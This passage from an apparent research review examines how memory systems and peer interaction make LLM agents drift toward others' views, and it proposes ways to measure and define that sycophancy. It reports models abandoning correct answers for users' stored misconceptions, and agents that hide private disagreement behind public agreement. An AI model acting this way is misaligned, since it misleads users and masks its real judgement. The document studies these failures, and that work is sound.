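Old and new preferences also interfered with each other. With the memory system Mem0, Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 53% of cases when it saw only the user's updated preference, but in 26% when it also saw the old one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 70% and 56%. These comparisons involve different questions, so some of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. They still suggest that a model shown both Isabella's persona and a neighbour's suggestion might not give each the right weight.

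Warning the model to use preferences only where appropriate, and not to let them override facts or task requirements, had mixed effects. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash saw the full conversation, the warning raised its accuracy on conflicts between memory and evidence from 59.7% to 91.3%, but lowered its accuracy on requests for personal recommendations from 60.3% to 43.3%. Accuracy on those requests also fell by 21 points with the memory system Mem0 and by 13 with A-Mem, but rose by one point with LightMem. Averaged over all five tasks, the warning improved results with the full conversation by about 5 points and slightly worsened them with Mem0 and A-Mem.

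The researchers also tried asking "Are you sure?" after the model had answered, and concluded that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. Their figures do not fit this conclusion well. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the full conversation, the challenge made it less likely to follow the user's mistaken beliefs on factual questions (23.0%, down from 32.7%), but also less likely to use the user's tastes correctly (37.0%, down from 79.3%). The model seems to have relied less on memory in both tasks, whether or not the memory was useful. In the contextual task, however, misuse of memory rose from 17% to 24%.

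### The memory keeps the belief and drops the objection

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that storage itself can cause the problem. The researchers simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about a scientific, medical or moral question. They later asked a model that question with no history, with the full chat history, or with the memories that a commercial system had extracted from that history. They measured how often a model that was right without history switched to the answer the misconception favoured.

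On scientific and medical questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 1.1% of cases with the chat history and between 2.6% and 3.7% with the memory systems. On moral questions, it switched in 5.7% of cases with the chat history, 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the chat history and 40.2% with Mem0. The moral questions came from scenarios on which people largely agree, so the models were not simply picking sides in open controversies.

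A model may be able to work out a scientific answer whatever its memory contains, but it has less to check a moral judgement against. If this explains the gap between scientific and moral questions, tastes should be at least as vulnerable as moral judgements. The moral questions have only two options, so any switch from a correct answer leads to the same wrong one. That difference in format doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 abandoned only about 5% of its correct scientific answers for any other option.

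Memory systems often store short statements about the user and leave out the assistant's replies. Bensal and colleagues tested this by varying how the original conversation went. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's misconception on moral questions.

| Original conversation | Full chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supports the misconception | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
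| Assistant objects and user does not give way | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objects and user accepts the correction | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the misconception or objected to it. Zep, which records the assistant's responses as well as the user's statements, passed on more of the objection. All three systems did much better when the user accepted the correction.

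Calling a text a memory also gave it more influence. The model adopted the misconception on 12.6% of the moral questions when the researchers put the original conversation into a plain prompt, and on 21.4% when they put it into a prompt written for memories. The memory prompt may lead the model to treat an old remark as an established fact about the user.

Xiang and colleagues found the full conversation about as harmful as extracted memories on factual questions, while Bensal and colleagues found it far safer. The assistants' replies in those conversations may explain part of the disagreement, since a full history protects a model only if it contains an objection. Even in Bensal and colleagues' study, the chat history did more harm when the assistant had supported the misconception. The two studies also used different questions and models.

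Condensed descriptions of a user carry a similar risk. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that a condensed user profile had the largest effect on how agreeable models were. Bensal and colleagues, by contrast, reduced the problem by replacing Mem0's memories with summaries of similar length. The results may differ because those summaries covered both sides of the conversation, whereas a profile describes only the user. Smallville's self-summary is closer to a profile, because it describes Isabella and has no set place for how an idea came up or who objected.

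Another benchmark, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines when models should forget long-term memories. Smallville's agents keep every memory, and old ones only rank lower. Forgetting might not have helped, because a recent suggestion would be among the last memories discarded. MemoryBank, one of the systems in *MemSyco-Bench*, lets memories weaken with time, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 59% of the factual questions correctly with it. The benchmark's short conversations gave this weakening little chance to help.

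### From users' memories to peers' suggestions

Both studies show that text from an earlier conversation can change a later answer even if nobody repeats it. Peers' remarks should have the same effect, since they also reach the model as text. Their context should be just as easy to lose. A system that stores a user's claim without the assistant's objection could also store a plan for a Shakespeare reading without recording that it was the neighbour who wanted it.

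The size of the effect is less certain. Developers build assistants to remember what users like and act on it, so a model may give a user's preference special weight. It has no such reason to favour what a neighbour suggests to Isabella. But a good assistant memory records the preference as the user's, whereas a stored reflection that Isabella is interested in literature describes the character the model is playing. The model might therefore follow the reflection more readily than it follows a user's opinion.

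Most of the tests have a correct answer, such as Canberra, so it is an error if the memory changes it. Only the tasks on updated and personal preferences concern tastes, and there the assistant is supposed to adopt what it remembers. Isabella's stored suggestion may have just filled a gap in her persona, which is not clearly an error.

In the KAIROS quiz, where the prompt still contained the earlier rounds, peers who had often agreed with an agent gained influence over it. In a town with long-term memory, how much of that record an agent saw would depend on retrieval. The agent might retrieve a neighbour's poor suggestion from yesterday but not their three good ones from last week, or the reverse. Neither memory study tested this, because each stored the views of a single user.

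### Design choices that might protect a persona

The simplest remedy is to put the agent's main preferences into every prompt, as Smallville already does with name, age and basic traits. A dislike of Shakespeare would then be in the prompt no matter which newer memories were retrieved. But it might still not affect the model's answers. Atif and colleagues found that many agents failed to express their assigned values even at the start. In Xiang and colleagues' test of memory against evidence, A-Mem retrieved both the memory and the evidence in almost every case, but Qwen3-8B still chose correctly only 26% of the time, compared with about 82% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Including preferences in every prompt will probably work better with stronger models.

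A persona that never changes also cannot acquire a new taste even when it has good reasons to, and Park and colleagues wanted their agents to develop. A designer might fix a few central preferences and let the others change. That would not have kept Isabella's view of literature from changing if her persona never mentioned literature.

Another option is to record who said what. "Ayesha suggested a Shakespeare reading for Isabella's party" is about as short as "Isabella discussed a Shakespeare reading", but it makes it harder to mistake Ayesha's interest for Isabella's. Bensal and colleagues tested a related change by having Mem0 process the assistant's turns as well as the user's. The model then adopted the misconception on 20.3% of the moral questions, down from 41.0%.

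The researchers used a crude method to get Mem0 to include the assistant's turns, which was to label them as the user's. The resulting memories often attributed both the misconception and its correction to the user, as a single conflicting view. The improvement therefore came from keeping the objection, even when it was attributed to the wrong speaker. An objection can help with a factual or moral question regardless of who raised it. Attribution matters more for a question about Isabella's own tastes, because a neighbour's opinion of Shakespeare, favourable or not, isn't hers. The researchers favour a version that keeps both positions and attributes them correctly.

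The researchers' summaries, which named both speakers' contributions, worked better still. With them, the model adopted the misconception on 12.8% of the moral questions, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. A written caveat that memories may be opinions or misconceptions was less effective, with an adoption rate of 26.5%, and lowered recall accuracy by a percentage point. However, the summaries could not reconcile new information with old, and the researchers expect them to get worse as conversations accumulate. They tested these remedies only on Mem0.

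Even if Isabella's memory accurately recorded who said what, it would still contain her polite reply. A system could store suggestions, agreements to act and expressions of liking as separate kinds of entry, so that "Isabella agreed to host a reading" would be evidence only about the party programme. But something would have to classify her replies, and if the same agreeable model did it, it might classify "What a lovely idea!" as an expression of liking. The strong effect of users' retractions suggests that a recorded refusal would protect the persona well, but Isabella rarely refused anything.

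The distinction may be easier to apply at the reflection stage. Because each Smallville reflection points to its evidence, a designer could reject any claim about an agent's tastes that rests only on other residents' proposals and the agent's replies to them. The claim that Isabella likes literature would need other support, such as a record of her choosing to read on a free afternoon. The check would have to follow the pointers back to the original observations, because otherwise an earlier reflection based only on such exchanges could count as the missing support.

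Filtering out misleading memories automatically looks harder. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a memory system would make a model abandon a correct answer, using the question, the memories or both. Most performed poorly, and the one clear exception did not hold across systems or subjects. Whether a memory misleads probably depends on the question as much as on the memory. For example, a record of the Shakespeare proposal is useful for answering a question about the party programme but misleading for one about what Isabella likes to read.

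A designer also needs rules for when a new preference replaces an old one. Xiang and colleagues suggest marking old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or only historical. The systems they tested often failed by continuing to use an outdated preference, when an assistant should normally follow the user's latest statement. If an agent with a persona followed the same rule, its tastes could change with each conversation. Its rule would have to depend on the source, so that the designer could replace an assigned preference outright but a peer's suggestion alone would change nothing.

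The agent's own statements are harder to handle. If Isabella tells one visitor that she loves literature, the system stores the remark and may retrieve it when the next visitor asks. Always trusting what she says about herself would make one agreeable answer permanent, but ignoring it would prevent her from ever changing her mind. A compromise would be to accept a new preference only after she has expressed it several times without anyone suggesting it, not counting times when the system had put her earlier statement back into the prompt.

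## How to measure a shift in stated preferences

Suppose Isabella says after the party that she likes English literature. To find out how much her neighbour's suggestion of a Shakespeare reading affected this answer, a researcher would have to compare it with the answer she would have given at the same moment without the suggestion. Nobody can get both answers from a person, who either heard the suggestion or didn't. But an agent's state is stored text, so a researcher can copy the agent just before the suggestion, then continue one copy with the suggestion and another without it.

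### Two interviews and a control run

The researcher saves the whole town on the morning before the neighbour speaks and asks a copy of Isabella how much she likes English literature, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The researcher then runs the town twice from the saved state. In one run the neighbour proposes the reading, while in the control run the two still meet and talk but the proposal never comes up. At the end of each run, the researcher asks a copy of Isabella the same question.

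Researchers should interview copies of the agents, because the memory system may store the interview too. If Isabella remembers rating literature 2, she may stick to that answer later. Ni and Zou's small Qwen model gave in to its peers far less often when it could see its own first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) therefore hid a model's first answer in some conditions before giving it advice. Advice against the hidden answer changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as ideal Bayesian reasoning would have, while supporting advice changed it by close to the ideal amount. Himmelstein and Budescu's *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change* examines whether stating a first judgement affects how people later revise it.

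*Lyfe Agents* resets the agent between repeated interviews, but within an interview the agent's memory updates after each question, so an early question can influence later answers. The agent also begins by summarising the 15 memories most relevant to the opening question. If that question were about literature, the summary would probably include the Shakespeare proposal before Isabella had said anything. Using a fresh copy for each question would stop one answer from affecting the next, but each result would still depend on the memories retrieved for that question.

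Interviewing the same saved copy of Isabella many times averages out only the chance variation in her answers. To average out the differences between runs, the researcher has to run the town simulation many times. If later ratings have a standard deviation of one point between runs, then with 20 runs of each kind, the difference between the two average ratings has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. A difference of 1.5 points would be unlikely to be due to chance, but one of 0.5 could easily be.

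A thousand interviews from a single pair of runs would not help measure a shift in stated preferences, because they would all share whatever accidents happened in those two runs. Usman and Williamson (2026) follow this principle in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, treating the 35,616 posts from their main experiment as a sample of 112 matched sets of runs.

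### The shift and the weight

Call Isabella's first rating s0, her later rating s1 and the position her neighbour suggested p. Two numbers describe the change:

shift = s1 − s0

weight = (s1 − s0) / (p − s0)

The weight, a measure from research on how people take advice, is the fraction of the distance from its first answer to the suggestion that the agent covers when it revises. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them other students' estimates and let them revise their own. In his sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an adviser says 1830. A student who then moved to 1885 would have covered 20 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the study. That average is not a benchmark for preferences, because the dates had correct answers and Yaniv paid a bonus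 for accuracy.

If Isabella first rates literature 2, her neighbour's position is 5 and she later rates it 4, the shift is 2 and the weight is 2/3, or about 0.67. Suppose that in the control run, where nobody mentions Shakespeare, her rating moves from 2 to 2.5. With c0 and c1 for the control ratings, the net figures are:

net shift = (s1 − s0) − (c1 − c0) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

net weight = net shift / (p − s0) = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5

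Both runs start from the same saved state, so c0 equals s0 and the net shift is s1 − c1. The first interview is still useful because it shows how far Isabella was from her neighbour's position and whether her rating had room to rise.

The weight is less reliable than the shift. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If Isabella's first rating averages 4.5, a chance movement of half a point gives a weight of 1 or −1, and if she starts at 5 the weight is undefined. It is safer to average the net shifts over all runs and divide once by the average distance. Yaniv also found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own opinion, so the same neighbour might seem more influential with an agent who already partly agreed.

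Choosing p is also a problem, because a neighbour who says "Let's have a Shakespeare reading" has not given a rating. A researcher could ask a copy of the neighbour to rate literature, or script a remark that states a clear position. If the researcher assumes a value instead, the weight depends on that assumption. With p at 4 instead of 5, the same ratings would give a net weight of 0.75, while the net shift would still be 1.5.

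### Leading questions

An agent that says yes to any leading question, such as "Do you like English literature?", might give a rating of 5 in both interviews, which would hide any effect the neighbour had. Alternatively, two days of friendly conversation might make Isabella more enthusiastic about everything, and then her rating of literature would rise along with the rest.

As a check, the researcher can ask another copy of the agent the reverse question, such as how dull it finds English literature. The combined score is (s + 6 − r)/2, where s is the rating for liking and r is the rating for dullness. An agent that answers 5 to both gets a 3, the middle of the scale. The researcher should also ask about a subject that nobody raised, such as astronomy. If Isabella's rating of astronomy rises one point more in the run with the proposal than in the control run, part of her new enthusiasm for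 literature is probably not specific to Shakespeare.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, a study from November 2026, includes reversed questions in its survey. Its agents rate six statements about electric-vehicle subsidies, three in favour and three against, on a scale from 1 to 7. For each rating, the researchers subtract 4, divide by 3 and reverse the sign if the statement is against subsidies. A weighted average of the results gives a stance between −1 and 1, and an agent that agreed equally with every statement would score 0. The agents' ratings of the two kinds of statement were strongly negatively correlated (−0.83 to −0.95), so indiscriminate agreement was not a major problem.

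Models do not always lean towards agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, sometimes as a choice between two options and sometimes as a yes/no question about one of them. In English, GPT-4o rejected that option 1,265 times out of 3,394 when it chose between the two and 2,145 times when it answered yes or no. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

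His results for questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" do not fit this conclusion well. Answering "no" here accepts the option, and GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, although it had chosen that option 2,129 times when shown both. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their earlier choices implied. The models seem to have avoided endorsing the statement in front of them, rather than favored a particular word. In De Marzo and colleagues' letter experiment, by contrast, models strongly favored "yes". Because the direction of the bias varies, a researcher has to ask the question both ways rather than subtract a standard correction.

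### Politeness and private interviews

Isabella may praise literature out of courtesy if the neighbour is standing at the cafe counter. The later interview should therefore be a separate call to the model, and no resident should see the answer.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) shows how misleading public statements can be on matters of opinion. YS instructed 16 of the 20 agents in each simulated group to oppose a norm privately, such as a rule that employees must work in the office five days a week. In the discussions, 64% to 94% of these dissenters made neutral or supportive statements, depending on the model. Their prompts told them that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed this instruction and the description of what the group seemed to think, the range was still 52% to 92%. But YS asked for private opinions only before the discussion, so the experiment cannot show whether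 any dissenters had changed their minds by the end.

Public statements can also hide a change. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss factual questions while three of them repeatedly argued for a false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other seven for their answers. These agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of cases but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, so reading only the discussion would have missed most of the effect.

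The private question asked agents to use both their knowledge and the discussion, so some might just have been summarising what the group had said. To check this, Huang and colleagues used the saved transcripts to ask each agent separately for its own answer and for the group's conclusion. When asked for their own answer, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one itself. Isabella's interviewer should likewise ask separately what she likes and what she and her guests decided to put on the programme.

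It may also help to ask Isabella what she thinks her guests want. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents made private decisions and then saw ambiguous public comments from their peers. They then reported a public decision and what they thought the group privately believed. The comments sometimes led agents to abandon sound private judgements for a view the group did not hold. Isabella might take one guest's casual remark as a sign that everyone wanted Shakespeare.

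Even in a private interview, the model may be polite to the interviewer. Promising that nobody else will see the answer could also affect it, by suggesting that the agent has something to hide. The control run helps with both problems because it uses the same interviewer, promise and question. It would not help if Isabella became more polite only about subjects she had recently discussed.

A single private interview can also come at an unrepresentative moment. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) describes an agent that switched to supporting a promotion in its public answers on the second turn. Over the next few turns, it increasingly adopted the social reasons for the switch in public but kept objecting off the record. If Isabella's private rating began to rise only several conversations after her public one, an interview straight after the proposal would miss the change.

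### Exposure without a recommendation

By the end of the party, Isabella's memory contains many mentions of Shakespeare, which could make the model more likely to bring up literature even if nobody had recommended it. To test this, the researcher needs a run with about as many mentions but no recommendation, such as one where Ayesha Khan talks about the deadlines for her Shakespeare thesis. An unsigned card would again separate the proposal from the person making it. Every run in this table starts from a rating of 2, and the later ratings are invented.

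| What happens in the run | Later rating |
|---|---|
| Nobody mentions Shakespeare | 2.5 |
| A neighbour talks about her thesis on Shakespeare | 3 |
| An unsigned card proposes a Shakespeare reading | 3.5 |
| A neighbour proposes a Shakespeare reading | 4 |

Isabella's stated preference shifts by 2 points in total, but it would have shifted by half a point without the neighbour's suggestion. Hearing about Shakespeare adds half a point, and the proposal adds another half point. Only the last half point is deference, because it depends on a neighbour having made the suggestion. The net shift of 1.5 points therefore measures the full effect of the neighbour's suggestion, including the 1 point that is not deference.

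The school-club experiment in *Lyfe Agents* is the closest to Isabella's case because it concerns what agents want to do. It also shows why this kind of control is needed. The researchers asked each student, "If you had to choose, which club do you want to join?" and sorted the answers into anime, soccer and indecisive. Each student gave three answers before the club fair and 18 afterwards, three in each of six runs.

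Neither Fatima, who likes music, nor Aaliyah ever chose the anime club beforehand, but in the later interviews Fatima chose it 56% of the time and Aaliyah 22%. The researchers attribute the difference to friendship. Fatima's best friend, Yi, has a crush on Arjun, who likes anime, and Yi eventually chose the anime club about 60% of the time.

However, neither Fatima nor Aaliyah had any memory of an anime or soccer club before the fair, so they were unlikely to name one. Learning that the clubs existed might alone have changed their answers. The researchers also counted answers naming any other club as indecisive, so if Fatima had asked for a music club before the fair, they would not have recorded a preference. In a control run, they could have told the students about both clubs without having anyone recruit for them.

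The comparison between Fatima and Aaliyah is better evidence of peer influence, because both started without knowing about the clubs. But 56% and 22% are only 10 and 4 answers out of 18, from six runs. The two students also had different backstories, and Fatima's interest in music may be closer to anime than Aaliyah's interests were. Lorenzo, who was recruiting for the anime club, went from choosing it in one of three interviews to choosing it in 78%. His campaigning may have strengthened his preference, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate this from the influence of his peers.

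Usman and Williamson matched exposure more strictly, though they studied policy opinions. In their August 2026 experiment, 12 agents posted about a policy for online platforms, such as labelling AI-generated content, and voted on one another's posts over six rounds. In some runs, a single hostile account argued for one side, while in others, four such accounts made the same argument in their own words. In both cases, every agent saw exactly one hostile post in each round after the first, along with four posts from its peers.

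The agents stated their positions on a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). In four small models, four accounts shifted the agents 0.057 points further towards the promoted side than one account did. In three larger models, the shift was 0.040 points smaller with four accounts than with one. Both differences could be due to chance. If the four accounts had also posted four times as much as the one, any extra effect could have come from the number of posts rather than the number of accounts. Every hostile post was a recommendation, so the experiment did not test the effect of mere mentions.

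Usman and Williamson also compared agents who saw five popular peer posts with agents who saw none. Seeing the posts made the agents' final posts slightly more alike in wording, by 0.008 in the small models and 0.011 in the larger ones on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Changes in opinion were less consistent. In the small models, the share of agents who stayed opposed to the promoted side was 3.9 percentage points lower when they saw peer posts, but the larger models showed no reliable change. Isabella might likewise pick up her neighbours' vocabulary and talk about sonnets without rating literature any higher.

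*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of people, offers a way to trace borrowed words. Participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot and then wrote advice about it. The researchers compared each participant's advice with the messages their chatbot had sent them and with messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. The advice was closer to the messages from the participant's own conversation, so the shared topic could not explain all of the similarity. For Isabella, the comparison messages could come from a different run in which a neighbour made the same proposal in other words.

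Free replies are also a poor substitute for ratings. In an exploratory stage, Usman and Williamson tried to detect automatically whether agents had accepted misinformation. A keyword search missed close paraphrases, and a measure of similarity in meaning confused endorsement with rebuttal. Two language models used as judges agreed on only 43.6% of their labels and disagreed on whether the treatments helped. Anyone who scores Isabella's free replies rather than using her ratings should check the scores against human readers' judgments.

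### The model's own leanings

The November 2026 drift study shows how easily a researcher could mistake a model's default leanings for peer influence. Ten agents discussed electric-vehicle subsidies over 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the others' previous statements, wrote its own, and then completed the six-item survey. In the control runs, the agents completed the surveys with their own earlier answers available, but neither read nor wrote statements.

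The researchers first used personas with evenly spread opinions and no firm commitment to a side. The standard deviation of the agents' stances started at 0.47. With Claude Opus 5, it fell to 0.16 after discussion and to 0.14 without any discussion, so the drop is not evidence of persuasion. With GPT-4.1, it fell to 0.34 after discussion and rose to 0.60 without it. Discussion therefore reduced the standard deviation for GPT-4.1 by 0.26, twice the 0.13 found by comparing only the stances before and after discussion.

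They then created five agents strongly in favour of subsidies and five strongly against. The table shows how far the agents moved on average from their assigned stances, on the scale from −1 to 1.

| Model | Movement with discussion | Movement without discussion | Agents still on their original side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 100% |
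| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its original side. The researchers use the term "alignment drift" for an agent's loss of its assigned stance during discussion, and they subtract the control figures to estimate how much of it is social. The social part is 0.25 for Claude Opus 5, about half of the total movement. For GPT-4.1 the difference is slightly negative, so discussion did not move its agents further from their assigned stances. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of agents in general.

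The social part may not be entirely due to peers. The researchers acknowledge that the control runs removed both writing and reading statements, and that repeatedly writing about a position may itself change an agent's stance. Runs in which agents wrote statements but read none would separate the effect of writing from that of reading. The study also used the assigned stances as starting points, so if an agent failed to express its persona in the first survey, that gap would count as movement even without peers.

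The movement figures ignore direction, so they cannot show how much weight an agent gave to a particular suggestion. Each agent also heard arguments from both sides rather than a proposal from one neighbour. Each model had only three to five runs per condition. The models ranked in a similar order when the researchers repeated the discussion among uncommitted agents with a different topic, the four-day working week (a correlation of 0.95), but both topics are economic policies rather than tastes.

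Researchers can also check for default leanings by reversing the suggestion. Usman and Williamson had the hostile accounts argue for a policy in half the runs and against it in the other half. The neighbour could likewise praise literature to one copy of Isabella and call it tedious to another, with both copies starting from a rating of 3. If praise raised her rating by 1.5 points but criticism lowered it by only 0.2, the model would probably be more willing to say that its characters like literature than that they dislike it. The neighbour's average effect would be 0.85 points in the suggested direction.

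### Removing the suggestion from memory

The control run shows whether the proposal changed Isabella's answer. Deleting it, and everything derived from it, from the memory of a copy tests whether the stored text is still responsible for her answer at the time of the interview. If sR is the copy's rating after the deletion:

effect of the memory = s1 − sR

In the worked example, Isabella's rating was 4 with the proposal and 2.5 in the control run. If her rating drops to 2.5 after the deletion, the deleted entries account for the whole net shift of 1.5. If it drops only to 3.5, they account for a third of the shift. The rest may come from something the researcher failed to delete, such as a sentence in her self-summary or a later conversation that the proposal led to.

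Deleting any memory changes which others fit into the prompt and can change how the system rescales their scores. The researcher should therefore delete an unrelated memory of similar age and importance, such as a conversation about decorations, from another copy of the agent. If this also lowers the agent's rating of literature by half a point, the effect of removing the proposal is smaller than it looks.

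The reverse test adds the proposal to the memory of the control run's Isabella, who never heard it. If her rating rises from 2.5 to 4, the stored proposal is enough to produce the higher rating. If it rises only to 3, her reply, the planning or her later reflections probably contributed the rest.

A researcher can also change part of a memory instead of deleting it. Huang and colleagues suspected that agents might repeat a false answer only to stay consistent with their earlier messages. They hid which of those messages were each agent's own, then asked again for its own answer. The share of false answers hardly changed (53.9%, compared with 53.1% when the agents could recognise their messages). In Isabella's case, a researcher could keep the neighbour's proposal but hide that she was the one who called it a lovely idea.

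These tests show how a suggestion reaches the later answer, but not whether Isabella deferred. Deleting a good argument could lower her rating just as much, so the comparison with the unsigned card is still necessary.

### What the agent says and what it chooses

A rating is quick to collect and can register small changes, but it may have little to do with what the agent does. Mooney and colleagues' agents gave opposing answers to a questionnaire but then rarely disagreed in conversation. The club question in *Lyfe Agents* has the same weakness, because students say which club they would choose but don't have to join one.

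In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), a language model asked directly how to divide £97 gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. Yet people who discussed the decision with the model did not donate different amounts from people who received no advice. The researchers conclude that attitudes a model expresses in isolation may not carry over into conversation. But the model may instead have argued for giving and failed to persuade anyone, so donations alone do not show how it behaved.

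Researchers could instead offer copies of Isabella a free evening and record what they choose. The options could be a poetry reading, a concert, a card game and a walk, listed in varying order. If the share choosing the reading rises from 10% to 40% after the neighbour's proposal, and from 10% to 15% in the control run, the net shift is 25 percentage points.

This avoids asking Isabella about literature, but it does not show why she chose the reading. She might go because a friend will be there or because her memory contains a plan to attend. The reading should therefore be unrelated to the party and involve none of her neighbours. Small changes in preference can also leave her choices unchanged. If her liking for poetry rises from 2 to 3 while her liking for music stays at 4, she may still go to the concert every time.

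Ratings and choices are not independent evidence, because the same model produces both, often from the same self-summary. If Isabella's summary includes an interest in literature, that may both raise her rating and lead her to choose the reading. She also gives up nothing by spending a simulated evening there. Agreement between her rating and her choice would at least show that the suggestion affects more than her answers to interviewers. The researcher should use separate copies of Isabella for the rating and the choice, because a copy that has just told an interviewer that she loves literature may choose the reading to be consistent.

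## Whether deference to peers is a form of sycophancy

Even if controlled runs showed that Isabella rates literature higher because a neighbour proposed a Shakespeare reading, researchers could disagree about whether she was being sycophantic. This matters in practice because developers already test models for sycophancy towards users and try to reduce it. Those tests and remedies may also work for deference to peers if it is the same behaviour. Otherwise, a model that resists deferring to users could still adopt its neighbours' tastes.

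### What the definitions count

In much of the research, a model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistaken claim, for example that Nice is the capital of France. This definition leaves out flattery and tone. It also leaves out agreement about tastes, because a user who loves opera has not made a mistake. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with checkable claims, while 30 covered agreement with opinions, preferences or values.

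*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on a broader definition of sycophancy. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in company. A model can preserve face by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge to them. The benchmark tests for four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or perspective, giving vague suggestions where clear guidance is due, accepting a doubtful premise, and siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

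Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of cases, and the people did so in 22%. To test moral judgment, they took 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the wrongdoer's side. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both sides that they were not at fault.

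ELEPHANT uses human replies as the baseline for advice, so a model that affirms users as often as people do scores zero. Cheng and colleagues also accept that validation can be appropriate, so a high score is not always a fault. ELEPHANT's broader definition of sycophancy can reverse a comparison between models. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark of factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

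*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more strictly, requiring a cue from the user that invites agreement, a reply that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, meaning independent and honest judgement. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count on their own. Ye and colleagues also describe a Bayesian definition by Atwell and colleagues (2025), which counts as sycophancy any shift towards a user's position beyond what a rational agent would make on the same evidence.

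All four definitions concern a user. The last column of this table shows how each would apply to Isabella's case if a neighbour could take the user's place.

| Definition | What it leaves out | Isabella's claim to like literature |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a mistaken claim | Tastes, praise and tone | Does not count, because the neighbour made no false claim |
| Preserving someone's self-image | Affirmation at the human rate | Praising the idea might count, but her later claim protects nobody's self-image |
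| Moving towards a cue at the cost of independent judgement | Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement | Counts only if she gave up a view of her own |
| Shifting more than the evidence supports | Changes that the evidence justifies | Counts if the proposal was no evidence about her tastes |

Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise research for not asking how people perceive it. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied perception in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* and, according to Ye and colleagues, found three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A reader might find Isabella's "Yes, I'm very interested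 in literature!" sycophantic for its excitement alone.

The case for calling her sycophantic rests on three premises:

1. Sycophancy is shifting what one says towards another party's view in order to please or agree with them, and not on the merits.
2. Agents that adopt their peers' interests do this.
3. It makes no difference whether the other party is a user or an agent.

### Sycophancy without a motive

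The phrase "in order to please" suggests a motive. Dictionary definitions generally include one too. Ye and colleagues summarise them as describing someone who praises powerful people insincerely for personal gain. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) finds that research on human communication similarly describes sycophancy as both slavish and instrumental (aimed at getting something). It adds that AI systems lack intentions and social position. By this standard, neither Isabella nor a chatbot that praises a bad poem is a sycophant.

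Most AI researchers avoid the problem by leaving motive out of the definition of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues treat it as a pattern in what models produce, because researchers usually cannot observe intent. This is reasonable, but without motive the definition no longer separates pleasing someone from being swayed by anything at all. In an extreme example from *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed two small models six lines asserting a wrong answer and attributed the lines to an unrelated random string. The models still gave up 52% of their correct answers, even though there was no speaker to please.

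A behavioural test could replace motive in the definition of sycophancy. If an agent's answer changes with what the other party hopes to hear while the evidence stays the same, the answer is aimed at pleasing in the only sense researchers can check. Suppose the neighbour suggests a Shakespeare reading but adds that he would be relieved if Isabella said no. If she still claims to love literature, her answer follows his suggestion, not his wishes. The definition can then apply to agents without any claim about what they feel.

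### Other explanations for the adopted interest

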